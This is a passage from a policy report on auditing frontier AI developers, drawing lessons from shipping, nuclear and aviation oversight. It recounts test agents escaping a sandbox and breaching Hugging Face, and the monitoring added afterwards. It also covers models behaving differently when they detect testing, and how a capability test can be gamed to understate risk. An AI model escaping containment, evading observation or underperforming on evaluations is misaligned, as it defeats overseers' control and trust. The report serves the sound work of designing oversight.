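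Anthropic's argument is familiar from shipping's classification societies, which also compete with one another. It is a good argument for a rule that binds everybody, and Anthropic thinks that having third parties oversee all frontier developers would probably be best. It is also a reason to expect companies to drop voluntary commitments when keeping them becomes expensive. A promise to stop matters most when the race between developers is close, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for that situation before it had arisen.

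OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility. Its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, found that version clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

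A company can also change a rule by redefining its trigger. Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold crossed if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the speed of progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally make training nine times more effective in a year, by using three times as much computing power three times as efficiently, a doubled pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI as doubling the pace if AI only offset a slowdown in progress from other sources, even if AI were by then responsible for a large part of the progress.

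Anthropic wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration but admits that this has been hard to define. Anthropic also decides where to set the threshold, even though it determines when the company must delay and when the company must accept an outside review of a redacted report.

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened it and others loosened it. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show it to at least 200 employees. It cited the company's growth and the need to protect sensitive information. The board must approve each change, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

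### Models that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but they got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

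Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A deadline for reporting incidents would not have helped, because OpenAI could not report its agents' involvement before discovering it.

OpenAI's corrective action included substantial technical changes as well as paperwork. It stopped relying on sandboxes alone and rebuilt its research systems so that models in training have no connection to the live internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Staff can now stop the models' output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI also added automated reviewers that monitor what the models do and alert a person if something looks wrong. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed,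 according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Few of the companies whose audits this report has described accepted a comparable burden to correct a finding.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, so a live alarm would have given OpenAI time to stop them. The replay is encouraging but not a hard test, because the engineers knew which incident they wanted to detect.

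On 20 September, another model in training used a network configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Its monitoring had clearly improved in the two months since the July attack, but a model could still reach the internet.

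Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for breaches, its earlier checks had missed them for up to three months.

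OpenAI initially gave three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, only two days on site to examine the July attack, and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The reviewers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Shipping auditors take samples because they cannot read everything. By using AI agents, these reviewers could cover far more, but less reliably.

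In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet, but if the number is roughly right, OpenAI had many smaller incidents to learn from.

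### Law in force, law to come, and promises

In December 2026, governments have some power to check frontier developers, but the duty to undergo regular independent audits still lies in the future.

| Measure | Status | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
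| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state can enforce the rules, but no regular audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit duty from 2028 | Independent auditors, every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise, September 2026 | An outside auditor for each company |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges, September 2026 | Outside researchers working inside the company |

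The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. METR (2025) published a template for frameworks under the code, with headings for outside assessors, resources for the people in charge of risk, and readiness for serious incidents.

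California relies more on the company's own document. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the state does not approve the framework first. A company can lower its standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

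A developer's best-known safety framework may also not be the legally binding one. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic addresses the law in separate documents. The attorney general could therefore have trouble enforcing a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the definition can leave out near misses. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. It is debatable whether the July attack met this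 definition.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the arrangements in shipping and offshore oil, because it provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certified developer could have used the certificate in its defence if sued for harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Certifiers under SB 813 could have the same incentive to be lenient as shipping's classification societies. A register would make it easier to see who had audited whom, but it would not remove that incentive.

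The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four research organisations:

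- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** will assess the behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.
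- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

This is far more time than a ship's auditors get, but Apollo's team has less access than an employee. OpenAI chooses which staff the team can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor gets access to the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones doubts that the assessments are independent at all. Its parent company is suing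 OpenAI, but the terms it criticises are largely those the assessors published themselves.

When OpenAI chooses the interviewees, the effect is much the same as when a manager chooses which files an auditor sees. OpenAI may pick these people simply because they know the subject. But if one engineer in twenty knows that a monitor often fails, and that engineer is not on the list, more interviews with the people on it will not help.

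Apollo is also limited in what it can publish, under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the monitoring was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

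OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which thezvi took as a sign that the company might be retreating from that pledge. He still welcomed the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. The terms are in some ways better than those in nuclear power, where the industry's own reviewers keep their grades secret. Apollo plans two public reports, each listing the questions it could not assess, so readers should be able to judge how much the restrictions mattered.

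## Which design rules carry over to AI developers, and where does the comparison fail?

Apollo Research's team at OpenAI can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has chosen. Shipowners pay the classification societies that audit them, and Boeing sets the salaries of the employees who approve its designs on the government's behalf. In all three cases, the company has some control over the people examining it. Accidents and audit data from other industries suggest seven rules for handling this and related problems, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

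### Seven rules and their support

In the table, support is "experimental" if researchers compared randomly chosen groups, and "repeated" if inquiries into unrelated accidents found the same failure. Repeated findings are weaker evidence because investigators seldom study companies that had the same fault but no accident. "Argued only" means the rule is reasonable but nobody has shown that it works.

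| Rule | A failure behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not choose or pay its auditor | Gujarat's auditors hid most of the breaches of the dust limit | Experimental, for pollution audits |
| Auditors watch work and drills as well as reading documents | Davis-Besse's auditors praised a cleaning they had not seen | Repeated |
| The internal safety officer can go to the board and the regulator | Designated persons in shipping had too little authority | Argued only |
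| Changes trigger a review | Boeing added new software to an old design | Repeated |
| Findings have deadlines and consequences | Canadian auditors reported the same gap in 2003 and 2010 | Repeated |
| Staff can report problems without penalty | Boeing employees and tanker crews feared retaliation | Repeated for the problem, argued only for the remedy |
| The regulator keeps its own experts and a full audit history | The FAA did not record which processes passed | Repeated |

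The experiment behind the first rule may apply better to AI models than to ferries. Gujarat's engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings of factory smoke, which changes from week to week. A saved version of an AI model does not change, so if a second team repeats a test on it several times and keeps getting a different result from the first team's, the two teams must have run the test differently, and the regulator can ask why.

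Finding somebody else to pay the auditors is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private audits for AI developers. Some of its more than forty contributors work for organisations that test models and could gain business from such a system, but the paper still warns against letting developers pay their auditors. It suggests that insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead, but doesn't recommend a particular option because there is so little evidence. By the paper's very rough estimate, an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, which a large developer could easily afford as a levy.

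Drills would be simple to arrange. OpenAI says its staff can stop its models' output within 35 seconds, so an auditor could arrive on a Sunday night and ask whoever is on duty to do it. Auditors also need to talk to employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that handing an auditor a million documents is as useless as handing over none.

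Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. Auditors at the lowest level mostly rely on what the company tells them and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice. Auditors at the second level spend months gathering direct evidence and can find such a gap in the areas they sample, but could still miss a secret training run. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The minimum would therefore not detect paper compliance, the most common failure in the other industries.

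The rule about the safety officer has the weakest support. Shipping has required the officer to have direct access to top management since the 1990s, but people in the industry still describe the post as weak. Keeping the officer out of the decisions she has to challenge may help more. Access to the regulator would help an officer the chief executive has overruled, though her colleagues might tell her less afterwards.

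AI developers should conduct a review when they make changes such as giving an existing model internet access, altering the software that monitors it or reorganising the team that tests it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit certificate should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be for the certificate to lapse.

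Companies can meet a deadline for fixing an audit finding by producing a new document, so an auditor should close the finding only after repeating the test that failed. Protecting staff who report problems may also be harder than in aviation, because many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be criticising. An engineer could lose money by reporting a serious fault even if nobody punishes them.

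### One commitment, rewritten

Suppose an AI developer promises to "evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities before release and apply appropriate safeguards". The developer could hardly break this promise, because an afternoon of testing would count as an evaluation and the developer decides which safeguards are appropriate.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such a promise more specific. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and sets a threshold for each. In the paper's invented example, a model that solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks requires a certain level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. The tolerance and the two thresholds are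 linked, so fixing any two determines the third. If the developer's safeguards fall short, it must stop development until they improve.

A rewritten commitment could borrow those thresholds and add the missing parts. The other numbers here are also invented.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of security is responsible. The chief risk officer, who runs no product and reports to the board, can stop the work. |
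| Trigger | The developer tests a model every time the computing power used to train it doubles, every three months, and before the model gets internet access or new tools. |
| Evidence | The developer records the model's score on a named set of hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off. At 60 per cent, the required security must already be in place. |
| Deadline | The board and the regulator receive the results within 14 days, and before anyone gives the model wider access. |
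| Outside check | An auditor whom the regulator assigns, and a levy pays for, repeats a random fifth of the tests and runs one unannounced security drill. |
| Consequence | If the security is inadequate or the results are late, training and use stop. They restart only when the auditor has repeated the failed check. |

This requirement is much better, but the developer can still meet it only on paper. The developer wants a low score on this test and can get one by not trying very hard. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the developer allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 30 per cent and no extra security is necessary. If it allows ten attempts, as a real attacker could make, and counts any success, the model scores about 97 per cent. An auditor who repeats the one-attempt test will also get about 30 per cent and will report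 that the developer's figures are accurate.

Security has a similar weakness. The developer can buy the required equipment, write the access rules, and still have engineers who share one password to save time. The drill might reveal this if the auditor happens to test that password.

The developer could also replace the set of tasks after seeing the score. To prevent this, the commitment could limit any change to models whose training has not yet begun. The regulator could likewise specify the number of attempts and ban shared passwords, but it can't close every gap this way without a very long rulebook. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors choose their own methods and measures, which seems the better remedy for the one-attempt test. But this approach makes the result depend heavily on the auditor's skill and makes developers harder to compare.

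The thresholds keep risk within the intended limit only if the estimate connecting them to the risk is accurate. Campos and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to calculate how much risk a given test score represents. If experts underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, a developer that meets every threshold will think its risk is 1 per cent a year when it is actually 10 per cent.

### Who should set the limits?

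A tolerance that sounds strict can allow a lot of risk. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10 per cent annual limit on the chance that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would allow a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack. Risk also adds up across companies. If five developers each accept a separate 1 per cent risk of a disaster every year, the public faces a nearly 5 per cent chance of at least one disaster each year.

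Campos and colleagues therefore think that regulators should set the risk tolerance, and that developers should do so only until there is a regulator. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, whereas AI developers largely decide for themselves. Aviation fits this contrast only partly. The FAA allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system less than once in a billion flight hours, but it leaves airlines to decide what risk is acceptable in their own safety management systems. It sets a number where engineers can calculate the risk, which they mostly can't yet do for AI models.

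Two proposals from November 2026 would give governments more control. Experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. California has enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on private verifiers and auditors.

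The other proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to their models and facilities. They would be more independent than OpenAI's current assessors because the government would employ them. But the resident inspector at Davis-Besse also worked inside the plant and missed the corrosion.

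Others want the industry to take on more of the oversight. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry groups key to improving safety. This is plausible, but hard to prove for nuclear power, because the industry's peer reviews and the government's resident inspectors arrived together.

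Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, also wants AI developers to review one another, with the state enforcing the rules. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he concedes that this could turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise, and argues that it works only under public authority. The difference in competition between the two industries supports his caution. When the nuclear companies founded their institute, most of them were utilities with regional monopolies, so a company lost few customers by helping another to improve. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, so they have more reason to hide what they know and more to gain from a rule that slows a rival.

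All these arrangements need a rule about publication. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that evaluators should control their own conclusions, while an independent security expert decides which details are too dangerous to publish. The public version would still record the conclusion, the reason for each omission and any serious disagreement. This would help with a problem in Apollo's agreement, under which OpenAI identifies the information that must stay confidential.

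### Could a developer make a safety case?

A safety case would make the developer responsible for showing that a model is acceptably safe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, support using them for AI but doubt that current methods are good enough. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aircraft engineers first describe the aircraft and its surroundings, list the hazards and write requirements that deal with them. Then they show that the finished system meets those requirements.

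According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has happened because engineers failed to build what the requirements described. Instead, the requirements left out a hazard. Their main example is the software in the 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

AI makes it harder both to show that a system meets its safety requirements and to identify its hazards. Engineers do not understand in detail how a trained model reaches its results, so they can't show that it will always meet a requirement. A general-purpose model is also used in many settings. The same model poses different hazards when it answers homework questions than when it runs a company's computers, and its developer may not know how each customer will use it.

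Bloomfield and Rushby propose protecting an unreliable component with a more reliable one, which they call a guard. The guard might be a simple program that blocks a model from taking certain actions. OpenAI's new monitoring and its decision to cut models in training off from the live internet roughly follow this idea. If the monitor is also an AI model, however, engineers will have the same trouble showing that it is reliable. It is therefore more realistic to make a safety case for one system in one setting, with its guards, than for a model in general.

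### Where the comparison is weak

The seven rules come largely from disasters, and AI has not yet had one on the scale of Piper Alpha. AI failures may also have different causes from those disasters. This does not favor direct rules over audits of a developer's own system. A direct rule usually names a specific cause, so its writer needs evidence from past accidents even more than an auditor does. Developers can still study near misses, including the 80 incidents that California alleges against OpenAI.

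Rapid change is a bigger problem for audits. Anthropic revises its policy so often that an annual audit could miss several versions. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would examine management once or twice a year and each new model when it appears, while software would continuously track how released models behave. This would let audits keep up, at some expense. Detailed legislation would be harder to keep current because, as the Robens committee complained, it takes years to write.

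The lack of a settled technical standard further weakens audits. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only check whether a developer has followed its own rules, which the developer may have made easy to follow. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on how to manage the new risks. Some new safety practices may undermine established ones.

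A regulator writing direct rules would face the same ignorance, except about hazards that people already understand. Since July 2026, people have known that a model in a hacking test may break out of its sandbox. A rule requiring such tests to run on computers with no route to the internet would be like a rule requiring a light on the ferry's bridge. An inspector can check either one without settling a scientific dispute.

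Because there are only a few leading AI developers, a private market in audits is less trustworthy, but government oversight is easier. An accounting firm's independence is in doubt when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, and an AI auditor with three equally large clients would get a third of its income from each. Paying auditors from a central fund could remove this dependence on individual clients. For government oversight, a regulator can station people at six companies far more easily than on thousands of ships.

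Qualified auditors are scarce. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. The European code of practice allows for the shortage by requiring an outside evaluation only if the developer can find a qualified evaluator. Politics could shrink the pool further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with the dangers of AI.

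The shortage is only a weak argument for direct regulation, because a regulator would have to hire from the same few hundred people. The FAA's oversight office for Boeing had 47 employees in 2021, so offices of that size for six AI developers would need 282 people. That is roughly the whole field, leaving few people for research or for checking the auditors' work. But a government could manage to train a few hundred more, so the shortage may be less severe than it sounds.

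Models that behave differently when tested have no good parallel in the other industries. A ferry company may put its best crew on duty for an auditor's visit, but the bow doors work the same way whether or not she is there. In August 2026, Transluce reported that AI models changed their behaviour depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

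If a model behaves badly in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test, a thousand tests will reveal about ten cases at most. This weakens audits as much as it weakens any law that relies on a model passing a test. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models show no sign of detecting observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that examining random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. The best response is probably to rely more on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves, such as an isolated network. This is a fairly strong argument for direct rules, because an inspector can test the network without trusting the model.

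The last difficulty is that harm can occur before release, as in the July attack, and an audit of the finished model comes too late to prevent it. Audits that start earlier have less of this problem. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk work before the main training run, partly because developers then face less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

Early harm also strengthens the case for requiring permission in advance, as Britain does for offshore platforms. An operator can describe in some detail what an oil platform will contain and how it could fail before it starts up, but a developer about to begin a training run can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and the forecast may be wrong. A permit for a training run would therefore have to be based mainly on what the developer already knows: whether the computers can reach the internet, how the monitoring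 works, and who has the authority to stop the run.
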